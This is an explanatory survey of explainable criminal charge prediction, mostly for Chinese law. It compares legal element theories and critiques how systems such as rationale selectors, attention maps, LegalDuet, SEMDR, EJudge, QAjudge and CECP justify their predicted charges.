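# Explaining Criminal Charge Predictions by Legal Clues and Statutory Elements

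## What charge prediction is and what its explanation must show

Charge prediction means naming the offence from a written description of the facts of a criminal case. Most of the research concerns Chinese criminal law and treats the task as one part of legal judgment prediction, which also covers the applicable statute article and the sentence. Many systems now also give reasons for the charge, usually by pointing to facts that satisfy the legal definition of the offence.

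*Through the MUD* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a short Chinese case in which a defendant named Hu hit a victim named Sun with a wooden cushion, and the injury to Sun's left abdomen reached the second degree of serious injury on the forensic scale. An older dataset labels the case only "intentional injury". A system may return only that charge, or it may also highlight the facts behind it, such as the blow with the cushion and the grade of the injury. Or it may reason element by element: Hu can bear criminal responsibility, the criminal law protects Sun's body, the blow caused the injury, and Hu meant to hurt Sun. The facts printed in the paper don't mention Hu's intent, so someone has to infer it from the blow. Of these outputs, only the element-by-element reasoning lets a reader see that inference and object to it.

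### From facts to a charge

A charge prediction system usually takes a fact description as input and returns one charge from a fixed list. *LegalDuet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. A language model converts the description F into a vector, a list of numbers. A final layer converts the vector into P(y | F), a probability for every charge y on the list, and the system returns the charge with the highest probability. Training raises the probability of the charge that the court chose. This calculation contains no legal reasons, so a system built this way needs something extra to explain its predictions.

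Models usually predict the charge together with the statute article and the sentence. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes this triplet as the dominant form of the task in criminal law. The facts should support the article, the article should support the charge, and the sentence should fit the charge. Some newer work does not use a fixed list of charges. In the benchmark *ChJGBench* (November 2026), the model writes a judgment, and a separate prompt then extracts each defendant's charges of conviction, leaving out allegations that the judgment did not adopt.

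Much of this research uses CAIL2018, a dataset named after the China AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the public database of the Supreme People's Court. The final dataset has 2,676,075 cases, 183 statute articles and 202 charges. Their sample entry, which also concerns a defendant named Hu, pairs a fact description with Article 234, the charge of intentional injury and a sentence of 12 months in prison.

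The dataset takes its facts from the fact section of finished judgments and its labels from their results. The input is therefore a court's account of what happened, written by people who knew the outcome, and a police file would be much messier. The dataset includes only cases with a single defendant and leaves out charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times. It also leaves out the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law because they do not belong to specific charges. However, those articles contain the general rules on intent, age, insanity and self-defence, which are a good part of what a lawyer would want an explanation to mention. The dataset also has no cases in which the defendant was found innocent.

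The dataset is also lopsided, with the ten most common charges accounting for 79.0% of the cases and the ten rarest for 0.12%. Xiao and colleagues trained a simple neural network that named the right charge in 97.6% of test cases. Its macro-recall was 21.4%, meaning that, on average across the charges, it found only about a fifth of the cases that belonged to each. A system can reach high accuracy on this dataset by being good at a few common offences.

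### Elements, and how legal systems arrange them

An element is a condition that conduct must satisfy to count as a given offence. Some elements are written in the statute. Article 264 of the Chinese Criminal Law, in the older wording printed in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), punishes anyone who steals "a relatively large amount of public or private property" or who steals repeatedly. A 2011 amendment added burglary, stealing while armed and pickpocketing. The article does not mention the thief's age or purpose in taking the property. Those conditions come from other articles and from legal doctrine, and doctrine also provides the scheme for checking all the elements.

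In China that scheme is the four-element theory. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, who tested prediction models against it, write that nearly all Chinese criminal judges use it to justify their decisions. A crime requires all four of these together:

- a subject, meaning a person or organisation that can bear criminal responsibility;
- an object, meaning the interest that the criminal law protects and the offence harms;
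- conduct, which includes the harmful act and, where the offence requires them, its result and the causal link between the two;
- a mental state, either intent or negligence, and for some offences a particular purpose as well.

"Object" is the confusing term. In a case of harbouring a fugitive, for example, Wei and colleagues give the object as the national judicial order. In a theft case, the term does not mean the stolen item.

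The four-element theory came from the Soviet Union. According to Jiang (2021), in *Strafrecht und Empirie*, China adopted Soviet criminal law scholarship after 1949, and the textbooks that followed the first Criminal Law of 1979 confirmed the four elements as the standard model. In the early 1990s some Chinese scholars began to bring back German and Japanese doctrine, and the two camps have argued ever since. Jiang writes that the courts still mostly follow the Soviet model.

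The rival is the three-stage test, which German scholars developed. Dubber describes the stages in *The Promise of German Criminal Law* (2005). The first checks whether the conduct satisfies every offence element in the statute. If it does, the second checks whether the conduct was unlawful or was justified, for example by self-defence. If it was unlawful, the third checks whether the person was culpable or is excused, for example by insanity. A woman who stabs an attacker in self-defence satisfies the offence elements but is cleared at the second stage. In his preface to Jiang's book, the German scholar Eric Hilgendorf writes that this approach has spread to Austria, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Greece, Turkey, Latin America, Japan and South Korea. He also includes China, though the test seems more accepted in its law faculties than in its courts. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty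 Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) applies the test in an AI system, using one prompt template for all three stages and changing the question from offence elements to grounds of justification to mental capacity.

Common-law countries such as England and the United States analyse crimes in terms of a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), and treat defences separately. India's criminal code, which British drafters first wrote, relies on the same ideas. The line between elements and defences is not always clear. Dubber, for example, treats it as open to debate whether the absence of consent is an element of the offence or consent is a separate defence.

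These differences change what an explanation has to contain. Chinese law recognises self-defence, but the four-element theory has no separate element for it. An explanation of the case of the woman and her attacker could therefore cover subject, object, conduct and mental state, and seem complete, without mentioning who attacked first. The same omission would be obvious under the three-stage test.

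### Theft, and a wallet on a bus

Theft illustrates the four elements well, and An and colleagues give both the standard analysis and a case that does not fit it. A sits next to B on a bus. B's wallet slips out of his or her pocket just before B gets off. A picks it up and gets off as soon as possible to return it, but cannot find B. B notices the loss and calls the police, who arrest A on suspicion of theft.

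| Element | What theft requires | The passenger with the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person aged 16 or over | A, whose age the description omits |
| Object | Public or private property | B's property |
| Conduct | Stealing a large amount, or stealing repeatedly | Picking up the wallet and leaving the bus with it |
| Mental state | Intent, with the purpose of illegal possession | A meant to return the wallet |

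An and colleagues count subject, object and conduct as satisfied. The mental state is missing, so there is no theft and A is innocent. That verdict depends on half a sentence about why A got off the bus. Everything else in the description (a wallet, a pocket, a call to the police, an arrest) would fit a real theft case, so the text could mislead a system that has learned which words go with which charge.

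The other three elements are a little less certain than that count suggests. The description gives neither A's age nor the value of the wallet, so a reader who marks "subject" and "conduct" as satisfied has assumed an adult and a large enough sum. It is also doubtful whether picking up a lost wallet is stealing at all. If A had decided to keep it, Article 270 might apply instead. In China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), that article covers a person who takes possession of property in their custody and refuses to return it, and its second paragraph extends the article to things that the owner has forgotten. A prosecutor would have to choose between the two charges based on whether B still had control of the wallet when A picked it up. In the case described, however, A wanted to give the wallet back, so the theft charge fails regardless because there was no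 purpose of illegal possession.

### Clues, rationales and two ways to judge them

A legal clue is a fact in the case description that bears on whether the conduct satisfies an element. A's attempt to find B is a legal clue that points towards innocence. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any phrase that helps to separate one charge from another, such as Liu and colleagues' examples of "without being detected" for theft and "when noticed" for robbery. These phrases are probably a sound guide to Chinese judgments, and "when noticed" tends to appear near the legally decisive fact, but being noticed is not an element of robbery. Under Article 269, a theft becomes punishable as robbery when the thief uses or threatens violence at the scene to hide the loot, resist arrest or destroy evidence. A thief who drops the goods and runs when the owner notices has not committed robbery under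 this article.

A rationale consists of the highlighted passages, written reasons or both that a system gives to support its prediction. Unlike the clues, which are in the case whether or not any system finds them, the rationale is part of the output. It can cite the right clue, omit it, or cite something that has no legal weight.

A rationale's plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader, and its faithfulness is how far it reflects what determined the model's prediction. A lawyer can judge plausibility by reading the rationale, but not faithfulness, which depends on how the model reached its prediction.

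Two cases from An and colleagues show that the same fact can help prove an element of an offence in one case but not in another. The offence is misappropriation of funds, which, as they state the rule, requires that the defendant take the money for more than three months and fail to return it before the investigation starts. In one case, an employee used their position to keep 131,000 yuan of the company's money and had not yet paid it back. This failure to repay is part of the conduct element. In the other, a defendant misappropriated 140,000 yuan for personal expenses and did not pay it back after the investigation had begun. The offence was already complete by then, so this failure to repay proves no element. An and colleagues found that Lawformer, a language model trained on Chinese legal cases, had learned to associate the words "did not pay back money" with the conduct element regardless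 of context.

Suppose a system with this habit handles the first case. It predicts misappropriation of funds, highlights the missing repayment, and writes that the employee withheld the company's money until investigators arrived. The charge is right and the reason is legally sound. But if the system would have reacted the same way to those words anywhere in the text, the timing that makes the reason sound played no part in the prediction, and the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. In the second case, the same habit would produce the same highlight, which would be wrong. The evidence concerns what the model's internal representations encode. It makes such a shortcut likely but does not show that the phrase alone settled any particular charge. An explanation can also be faithful but unpersuasive. A system that reported "these words usually go with this charge" might describe its prediction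 accurately, but it would not persuade a court.

Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argued that an explanation constructed by a separate tool after the prediction can raise questions of due process, because it may mislead its reader about the actual basis of a decision. His examples were veterans' benefits and disputes over internet domain names, but the same concern applies to criminal charge prediction.

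### What a complete explanation contains

A complete explanation must give the rule, a fact for each element, the inference connecting each fact to its element, and the reason for rejecting a similar charge. The rule and the facts are fairly easy to supply, but lawyers would disagree about the inferences and the choice between similar charges.

Another case from Wei and colleagues shows the difference. Liu fell out with a neighbour, Yu. They fought, Liu stabbed Yu with a knife, and Yu died of blood loss from a ruptured femoral artery. The charge was intentional injury, so the rule is Article 234. Doctoral students in law annotated the case. They named Liu as the subject and citizens' personal and democratic rights as the object, and marked the stabbing as the act and the death as its result. For the mental state, they marked the words "due to a dispute".

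A dispute is a motive, however, and intentional injury requires intent. Linking the two takes a further inference, such as that a person angry enough to stab a neighbour with a knife means to wound him. The annotators were asked only to select passages, so they weren't at fault for leaving this inference out, but an explanation should include it. Because Yu died, an explanation should also show why the charge was not intentional homicide. The two charges differ in whether Liu meant to kill or only to hurt, and "due to a dispute" is compatible with either. A stab to the thigh is at least some evidence against an intent to kill, although the femoral artery runs through the thigh. Including this evidence in the explanation would give the defence or the prosecution something to argue with.

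The case also has a second defendant, Wang, who knew what Liu had done and helped him escape justice for 15 years. Wang's charge is harbouring. Each defendant needs a separate explanation, because every element has to be worked out again for Wang from the same description.

Branting's paper supports the demand for a rejected alternative on more general grounds. He writes that useful explanations are typically contrastive, meaning that they identify how something differs from what the reader expected. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026), for example, prompts its model to explain why specific articles apply over others. It is harder to measure whether the resulting explanation is good. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to write out facts, statute, charge and sentence in order, because a model can name the correct charge while relying on statutes that the facts do not support. Their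 training rewards agreement between neighbouring steps, and it checks the step from statute to charge against a table of which articles go with which charges. The table can confirm that Article 234 goes with intentional injury, but not whether the defendant Liu meant to kill Yu. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards do not fully capture why particular facts satisfy an element, or why a neighbouring charge should be excluded.

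## Finding the facts that decide the charge

An explanation needs a fact for each element, so a system has to pick those facts out of a description that may run to hundreds of words. Until about 2024, most systems scored every word, phrase or sentence in the description and returned those with the highest scores. The scores were hard to learn, because published Chinese judgments state the charge but don't highlight the facts that decided it. Researchers therefore tried to infer those facts from the charges.

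### Selecting phrases by reinforcement learning

*Interpretable Rationale Augmented Charge Prediction System* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2018) presents a selector that learns from charge labels alone. *Interpretable Charge Prediction for Criminal Cases with Dynamic Rationale Attention* (Chao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) develops this selector further and says that a good rationale should be short, decide the charge, and consist of pieces that are complete in meaning.

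The system parses the grammar and cuts each sentence into phrases of at most six words, with an average of 2.8, so that each piece has a complete meaning. A reader can't know what happened from a single word such as "knife", and the important part can be hard to find in a whole sentence. The system also replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders, which reduces noise but deletes some legal clues. A theft of 20 yuan and a theft of 20,000 yuan look the same afterwards, although the amount can decide whether there was a crime at all.

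A neural network then processes the phrases in both directions and gives each one a probability of belonging to the rationale. The system draws a yes or no for each phrase according to that probability. Another network, the rewarder, receives only the chosen phrases and predicts the charge from them. Training tries to make the following penalty, or loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖predicted charge − correct charge‖² + λ · |number of chosen phrases − η|

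The squared term is small when the chosen phrases are enough to name the charge. The other term keeps the rationale short by penalising any departure from a target number of phrases, η, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Jiang and colleagues set η to 7. Chao and colleagues found that predictions stopped improving at about 13.

Both papers use the example of a man named Chen, who with eight or nine others stopped Lee on a motorcycle and beat Lee with a steel pipe and a knife, causing a minor wound. If the system selects only the phrases about the road and the town, the rewarder cannot predict the charge, so the loss is high and training makes that selection less likely. A selection that includes the beating and the wound leads to the right charge and becomes relatively more likely. An average description has nearly 80 phrases, which allows more than 10²³ selections, so training samples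 a few and adjusts the probabilities based on their losses, a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning.

The system is not given labels for the phrases that matter in law. It is trained to select phrases that help the rewarder predict the charge, and these may not be legally relevant. In one example, a thief enters a bedroom while the owner is out, and Jiang and colleagues mark the owner's absence as the key point. Absence is not an element of theft, since taking property while the owner is asleep nearby is still theft. It probably just occurs more often in theft cases than in robberies. Other selections fit the law better. In one case, the system selected a salesman's use of his position to take phones from a company warehouse, which separates embezzlement from theft. In another, it selected a hunter's fall on slippery ground before his gun went off, which makes the death negligent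 rather than intentional homicide.

In Chao and colleagues' tests, a simple network predicted charges less accurately from the rationales alone than from full descriptions. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common charges equal weight, was 0.781 on full descriptions and 0.750 on rationales of about 36 words, roughly a sixth of the text. Both teams therefore froze the selector and trained a new classifier on the whole description, with extra weight on the selected words. In the 2019 version this raised macro-F1 to 0.810. But the final classifier also receives all the text that the selector rejected, so the highlighted phrases are no longer the only basis for its predictions. Chao and colleagues still present these phrases as reflecting how the model operates, but that description fits the rewarder better than the classifier that predicts the charge.

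To test the highlights, Jiang and colleagues asked three legal professionals to mark the sentences that mention illegal behaviour in 1,000 documents, and kept those that at least two had marked. Against these sentences, the selector's F1 was 0.759, compared with 0.685 for highlighting by attention, an older method. F1 combines the share of a system's choices that were right with the share of the right sentences it found. The test is rather forgiving, because one chosen phrase earns credit for its whole sentence. The hunter's slip and the victim's death are in the same sentence, so a system that highlighted only the death would have scored as well as one that highlighted the slip, which is the fact that decides the charge.

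### Attention weights as highlights

With attention, the network needs no separate selector. It calculates a vector hₜ and a weight aₜ for each word t, and represents the case by the weighted sum Σ aₜhₜ, where the weights add up to 1. Many papers colour the words with the largest weights and print the resulting heat map as an explanation.

Chao and colleagues give an example involving a death after a quarrel. The victim told the defendant that he had heart disease, but the defendant kept fighting him for a mobile phone, and the victim collapsed and died. An ordinary attention model predicted intentional homicide. The model with rationales correctly predicted negligent homicide, which Chao and colleagues attribute to the weight it gave to the fight for the phone. A lawyer would probably look first at the warning about the heart disease, which bears on whether the defendant could foresee the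 death, but the warning is not among the phrases they single out.

A word can have a very high weight without having caused the prediction. In Chao and colleagues' classifier, the score for a charge c is, apart from a constant, Σ aₜ(w_c · hₜ), where w_c is a vector the network has learned for that charge. Each word therefore contributes its weight, aₜ, multiplied by w_c · hₜ, which measures how strongly the word's vector points towards the charge. Suppose "knife" has a weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.1 for robbery, while "returned" has a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of −2. "Knife" adds 0.05 to the robbery score and "returned" subtracts 0.2, but the heat map shows "knife" as five times as important. The weights are also the same for every charge, so they cannot show whether a word counted for robbery or against it.

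The vector for a word also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight on "knife" may reflect something in the next clause. Finding out whether a word mattered requires changing it and running the model again.

### What LegalDuet means by legal clues

LegalDuet, the system by Xu, Dai and colleagues whose basic prediction step appeared earlier, uses "legal clues" loosely to mean telltale phrases, such as "forcefully took" and "discreetly took". It trains a language model in two ways to give cases with different charges clearly different vectors, but does not extract the phrases themselves.

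The training method is contrastive, which means that the model learns by comparing a case with a right match and several wrong ones. In law case clustering, the matches are other cases. An existing model called SAILER retrieves similar cases, and the training program takes the most similar one with the same charge and statute article as the right match F⁺. The wrong matches F⁻ include cases that are also very similar but have a different charge or article. The loss is:

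loss = −log [ exp(sim(F, F⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(F, F⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(F, F⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and the loss falls as F moves towards F⁺ and away from each F⁻. Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.05, so small differences between similar cases have a large effect on training. A difference of 0.1 in similarity changes a term in this formula by a factor of about seven.

Legal decision matching compares a case with possible decisions, which are short texts that each combine an article, a definition of the charge and the charge itself. A separate classifier supplies three plausible but wrong articles and three plausible but wrong charges. Combining these with the correct article and charge gives 15 wrong decisions, some of which pair the right charge with the wrong article. The model has to place the case closest to the correct decision.

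On the smaller of two test sets from CAIL2018, adding both kinds of training to SAILER raised macro-F1 for charges modestly, from 0.876 to 0.883. A weaker model, BERT-xs, gained more, from 0.823 to 0.839. Both models give the user a charge, an article and a sentence, but no reasons. The clues appear only in the appendix, where Xu and colleagues colour words by attention and interpret the result themselves.

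One of their examples shows how uncertain that interpretation is. A former security guard named Qian set fire to a scale model of a housing development in a sales office. Fearing that the fire might spread to the homes upstairs, he put it out and called the police. SAILER predicted arson, and LegalDuet correctly predicted intentional damage to property. Xu and colleagues note that LegalDuet gave higher weights to "fearing", "spread" and "residence", which they take as signs that Qian did not endanger the public. But LegalDuet also gave weight to the prosecution's allegation, included in the input, that he "deliberately caused damage to public and private property". This phrase almost names the charge, and the heat map cannot show whether the model relied on it or on the facts of the fire. *MultiJustice* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) guards against such leaks by masking the exact names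 of charges in its case descriptions, but that would not remove a paraphrase like this one.

### A filter that shows its clues

*SEMDR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to giving the reader an explanation. The system keeps only the motivation, the action and the harm, and the paper's opening example shows the rest struck through. A language model turns the text that is kept into a vector. A graph links charges to past cases, so each charge's vector includes information from cases decided under it. The system returns the charge whose vector best matches the case.

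In one case, two men forced a traveller to buy insurance before boarding a bus, and took cash, a bank card, a phone and a gold necklace. A version of SEMDR without the graph predicted fraud, while the full model predicted robbery and displayed the passages containing "forced" and "coerced". These words are legal clues because coercion is part of the definition of robbery.

However, the visible filter contributed less than the hidden graph. Adding the filter alone to a basic model raised charge accuracy from 63.7% to 69.1%, while adding the graph alone raised it to 87.7%. The three headings also omit some relevant facts. A defendant's age is not motivation, action or harm, so a strict filter would delete it, even though it decides whether a child can be guilty of theft. The team measured only the predictions and did not ask lawyers or other users about the displayed text.

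### Several defendants in one description

A highlighted verb does not show who did the act. In another case from the LegalDuet appendix, a father went to a house to look for his children, and a woman there locked the door on him. BERT-xs gave a high weight to "locked" and predicted that the father was guilty of illegal detention. The problem is much worse with several defendants, because one description can contain the elements of several offences by different people. Chao and colleagues avoided it by leaving out cases with more than one suspect.

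MUD, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, consists of 2,856 such cases, with 7,128 defendant-charge pairs and 22 different charges. For each defendant, annotators named the protected interest and selected the sentences about the act, its result and the mental state. Three people annotated each case independently, and experts discussed cases where the annotations overlapped by less than 96%.

The labels are still not perfect. In a sample entry, a man hides his brother after a stabbing, and the labelled charge is concealing the proceeds of crime. The printed facts include no proceeds, and the benchmark's definition of harbouring fits them better.

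Wei and colleagues also built a model, EJudge, that selects facts separately for each defendant:

1. The element selector receives the defendant's name together with the description, and estimates which type of element each sentence concerns.
2. The category selector uses the description and the selected sentences to predict a broad group of offences, such as those against property.
3. The rule selector compares the selected sentences with the legal definition of each charge in the likely groups.
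4. The verifier multiplies the scores for group and definition, and returns the charge with the highest product.

Wei and colleagues call a case hard when at least two defendants face different charges. They compared EJudge with RoBERTa, a general language model, on 175 such cases.

| System and input | Defendants with the right charge | Macro-F1 | Cases with every charge right |
|---|---|---|---|
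| RoBERTa, description only | 74.0% | 0.646 | 51.4% |
| RoBERTa, with extracted elements | 74.8% | 0.660 | 54.8% |
| EJudge, with extracted elements | 74.5% | 0.740 | 54.0% |
| EJudge, with human-annotated elements | 78.0% | 0.784 | 59.8% |

EJudge's advantage is mainly in macro-F1, so it is better at predicting rarer charges but gets the charge right for very few additional defendants. Its selector is one weak point, since about a quarter of its selections on hard cases did not match the annotated sentences. But even when given the facts that people had selected, EJudge got at least one charge wrong in two out of five hard cases, so better selection would not have fixed those errors.

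Extra defendants affect accuracy less when they all face the same charge. EJudge got every charge right in 82.0% of these cases. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with InternLM2, a Chinese language model that they trained on each type of case. Its accuracy was 84.6% for one defendant with one charge and 81.4% for several defendants with one charge, but 56.2% for several defendants with several charges.

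Wei and colleagues tested three early large language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and GLM-130B. The best of them got every charge right in 59.7% of all test cases, against 71.3% for EJudge. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models could name the charges in a case but not assign them to the right people. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that multi-defendant cases were still difficult for OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

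### Written instructions in place of trained selectors

Newer systems ask a large language model for the facts directly. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) instructs the model to predict whether an Indian court will accept an appeal or petition and then highlight the key sentences. The model predicts the outcome of a case rather than a criminal charge, but the same request works for either.

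Chinese systems often use a structured list instead. *LegalGraphRAG* has a model sort keywords under the defendant, the criminal behaviour, the victim and the mental state. Its sample output includes "Adult", "Theft", "Large Amount" and "Direct Intent". These keywords are not quotations, unlike the phrases that Jiang and colleagues' system selected. "Direct Intent" is a legal conclusion and "Theft" is the charge itself, so the model has already done legal reasoning in a step meant only to collect facts. The prompt also instructs the model to replace specific amounts with general descriptions, which makes "Large Amount" harder to check.

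The role a prompt assigns to the model can also matter. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses a prosecutor agent with the stated goal of accusing the defendant. A later step combines the prosecutor's account with another analyst's and fills in a form based on the statutes. For general provisions, such as the defendant being under 18, the form lists only those that are true, so a missing entry may mean that the defendant is an adult or that the case description doesn't give an age.

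Other instructions are meant to prevent particular mistakes. Those in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) require the model to list every separate act, find possible charges for each, and check all the elements before choosing. They also tell it not to pick a charge by keyword, which is the weakness of the older selectors. But they treat numbered paragraphs as always giving separate charges, although three thefts described in three paragraphs would normally lead to a single charge of theft. *CLEAR* (2025) first retrieves legal rules, then uses them to guide the model's analysis of the facts. This order seems better, because a fact is decisive only in relation to a rule.

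The training data can undermine this kind of extraction. Kang and colleagues have a teacher model write reasoning that starts with the key facts, then train a smaller model to produce the same kind of text. The teacher receives the court's judgment along with the case, so it selects the facts with the answer already in its input. The smaller model therefore learns from examples in which the facts always lead clearly to the charge.

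### From the highlighted fact to the element

Wei and colleagues illustrate EJudge's explanations mainly with a fight over a taxi. Zhu quarrelled with Xing and phoned Jiang, who arrived with Wang, carrying sticks and daggers. They fought two men Xing had gathered, and Wang stabbed both, seriously injuring one. EJudge correctly predicted affray, or group fighting, for Zhu and Jiang, and intentional injury for Wang. It also selected the right act for each of them: Zhu's phone call, Jiang's arrival with weapons and Wang's stabbing of the two men.

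However, EJudge outputs "Not Mentioned" for Wang's mental state, although the charge requires intent. A reader can infer intent from the stabbing, as a court would, but EJudge does not state that inference. It also doesn't explain why Wang's charge differs from the others'. Its highlights include the injury but omit the rule in Article 292 of the Criminal Law that an affray causing serious injury counts as intentional injury.

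Qian's fire in the sales office is even more open to argument. Xu and colleagues read his fear that the flames would spread as a sign that he did not threaten public safety. A prosecutor could use the same words to argue that the fire was dangerous and that Qian knew it, which would support an arson charge.

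## Matching facts to elements and telling similar charges apart

The disagreement over Qian's fire is about what a fact proves, and highlighting the fact can't settle that. A system also has to connect each fact to an element and decide whether the fact satisfies it. This matters most for similar charges, which share most of their elements and differ in one. Chinese researchers often test their systems on theft, fraud, robbery and forcible seizure, because all four involve taking someone else's property.

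### Two gold necklaces

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Graph to Word Bag*, compare two cases about gold necklaces. In one, the defendant pulled a necklace off an unprepared victim's neck. The charge was forcible seizure, which the paper calls "snatch". In the other, the defendant beat the victim and took the necklace, and the charge was robbery.

| Element | Forcible seizure (Article 267) | Robbery (Article 263) | The two necklace cases |
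|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person aged 16 or over | A person aged 14 or over | Neither description gives an age |
| Object | Property | Property and the victim's person | A necklace in both; the beating also harms the victim |
| Conduct | Taking by sudden force on the thing itself; a relatively large amount, or repeated seizures | Taking by violence, coercion or other means against a person; no minimum amount | Pulling off a necklace worth 63,202 yuan; beating the victim and taking one worth 1,060.91 yuan |
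| Mental state | Intent, with the purpose of illegal possession | The same | Inferred from the taking in both |

The charge depends on whether the defendant beat the victim to get the necklace. If the first defendant had done so, the charge would be robbery. Without the beating, the second case could not be robbery, but it might not be forcible seizure either, because a single seizure has to involve a relatively large amount. In 2013 China's highest court and highest prosecution office set the minimum at between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan and let each province choose a figure in that range. A necklace worth 1,060.91 yuan would meet the minimum only in some provinces.

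Other facts can also move a case across this line. Under the second paragraph of Article 267, forcible seizure by someone carrying a lethal weapon counts as robbery, even if the weapon stays in a pocket. Article 269, which turns some thefts into robberies, applies in the same way to a seizure followed by violence. The torn necklace is also close to the line, since pulling it off puts some force on the victim's neck. If the victim had held on and the defendant had dragged them until they let go, a court would probably call it robbery. An and colleagues found that charge prediction models can be insensitive to small differences like these.

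### Ten yes/no attributes

In *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to teach a model such differences directly. They trained an ordinary network and listed the charges it confused. Three master's students in criminal law used this list to define ten attributes, including violence, death, physical injury, intentional crime and the purpose of illegal possession. The students then marked each of 149 charges "yes", "no" or "not available" for every attribute, which took less than ten hours. For example, manslaughter is marked "yes" for death and "no" for intentional crime.

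The model calculates a separate attention-weighted vector for each attribute and predicts yes or no from it. It then averages the ten vectors, joins the average to a general vector for the whole description, and predicts the charge from the combination. Training minimises this loss:

loss = charge loss + α · attribute loss

Hu and colleagues set α to 1 and skipped the attributes marked "not available" for the charge in question.

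The method helped most with rare charges. On the smallest of three datasets, it raised macro-F1 for the 49 rarest charges to 0.497, from 0.326 for a similar network without attributes. For the most common charges, macro-F1 rose only from 0.833 to 0.852. This makes sense because a model can learn to recognize violence from hundreds of cases of common charges and apply that to a charge with only ten cases.

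However, Hu and colleagues gave each case the attributes of its charge instead of labelling cases individually. If robbery is "yes" for violence, as their main example suggests, a robber who only made threats is labelled violent in training. In that example, a man broke into a dormitory, took two phones, a wallet and a tablet, and attacked the victim when someone found him. "Violence: yes" separates this from an ordinary theft, but it omits his purpose in attacking, which is decisive under Article 269.

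The answers also don't restrict which charge the model predicts. It predicts the charge from the vectors used to produce the answers, so it could return "violence: no" together with "robbery". Ten attributes are also too few to distinguish every charge in a criminal code. For example, illegally granting loans and illegally taking deposits from the public have the same ten answers.

### Questions asked in sequence

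*Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents QAjudge, a system that bases its prediction on answers to questions about the case. One network selects a question from a fixed list, and another answers it from the fact description. After several rounds, a separate model predicts the judgment. Zhong and colleagues report that QAjudge performed about as well as the leading systems of the time.

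This improves faithfulness, because a reader who has the questions and answers has everything the final model used. The weak point is now the answering network, which gives no reasons for its answers and can be wrong about, for example, whether the defendant used violence.

Another problem is that the system may not ask enough questions. The published code by Zhong and colleagues limits how many it can ask, and training rewards it for asking few. A court has to be satisfied on every element, but a system with this reward can stop once the answers point clearly to one charge, even though Zhong and colleagues name the presumption of innocence as one of their principles. In the case of the wallet on the bus, questions about who owned the wallet and who took it might be enough to suggest theft, and the system might never ask why the passenger got off the bus.

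Language models can now decide whether a charge applies and give their reasoning in the same response. *RLJP* (2025) prompts a model with the facts, the text of the statute article and a written rule for one charge. The model reasons step by step, then answers whether the defendant should be convicted of that charge. It can answer no, and a reader can check its reasoning against the rule. But if the rule leaves out a condition, the model may not consider it.

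### Matching facts to the elements of every charge

The next group of systems uses the elements of each charge instead of general questions. *Charge prediction modeling with interpretation enhancement driven by double-layer criminal system* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) first uses the objective elements, such as the act, to list candidate charges. It then narrows the list with logical rules about the subjective elements, such as intent.

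Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Charge Prediction by Constitutive Elements Matching of Crimes*, object that this leaves out two of the four elements. In their example, taking cables from a warehouse is theft, but taking cables in use for communication is damage to communication equipment, because it harms a different interest. A system that uses only the act and the intent could easily miss this difference.

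Their own system, CECP, has a text for each of the four elements of every charge. It selects sentences from the case in a fixed order: conduct, subject, mental state, object. The order follows an investigation. In an arson case, officials discover a fire, find out whether a person caused it, ask whether that person meant to, and then consider whether it endangered the public. For each element in turn, CECP does the following:

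1. It compares the sentences it has already selected for that element with the element's description under every charge.
2. It combines these descriptions into a weighted average, in which the most relevant charges count most.
3. It selects another sentence, using this average and a record of its earlier selections.
4. It moves to the next element, and returns to conduct after object, until it has selected a preset number of sentences.

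A classifier then predicts the charge from the selected sentences and the averaged descriptions. Like the phrase selector by Jiang and colleagues, CECP learns which sentences to select by trial and error. It receives a reward when the prediction is correct and a penalty when it is wrong or when CECP selects the same sentence again.

On the smallest dataset from Hu and colleagues, CECP reached a macro-F1 of 0.694, compared with 0.649 for the ten-attribute model. On CAIL2018 the gap was smaller, at 0.852 to 0.834. Results got worse when Zhao and colleagues tried two other orders of elements, which is some evidence that the legal order helps. But these scores measure only charge prediction. To show that the sentences fit the elements, the paper offers a case study of one conviction for abuse of power.

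CECP also combines the elements in a way that the law does not. The four-element theory requires all of them together:

guilty of c = subject AND object AND conduct AND mental state

CECP's final step is a linear classifier, which adds up contributions:

score for c = subject part + object part + conduct part + mental state part + constant

Suppose the contributions to a case's theft score are 2, 2, 4 and −3, for a total of 5, and the next-highest charge scores 1. CECP would predict theft, even though the −3 may mean that the defendant intended to return the property. That intent would rule out theft, as it did for the passenger with the wallet.

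### Where the descriptions of the elements come from

A matching system can only be as good as its descriptions of the elements. Statutes are the obvious source of these descriptions, but their articles are often too brief, as the theft article shows, and some cover several charges.

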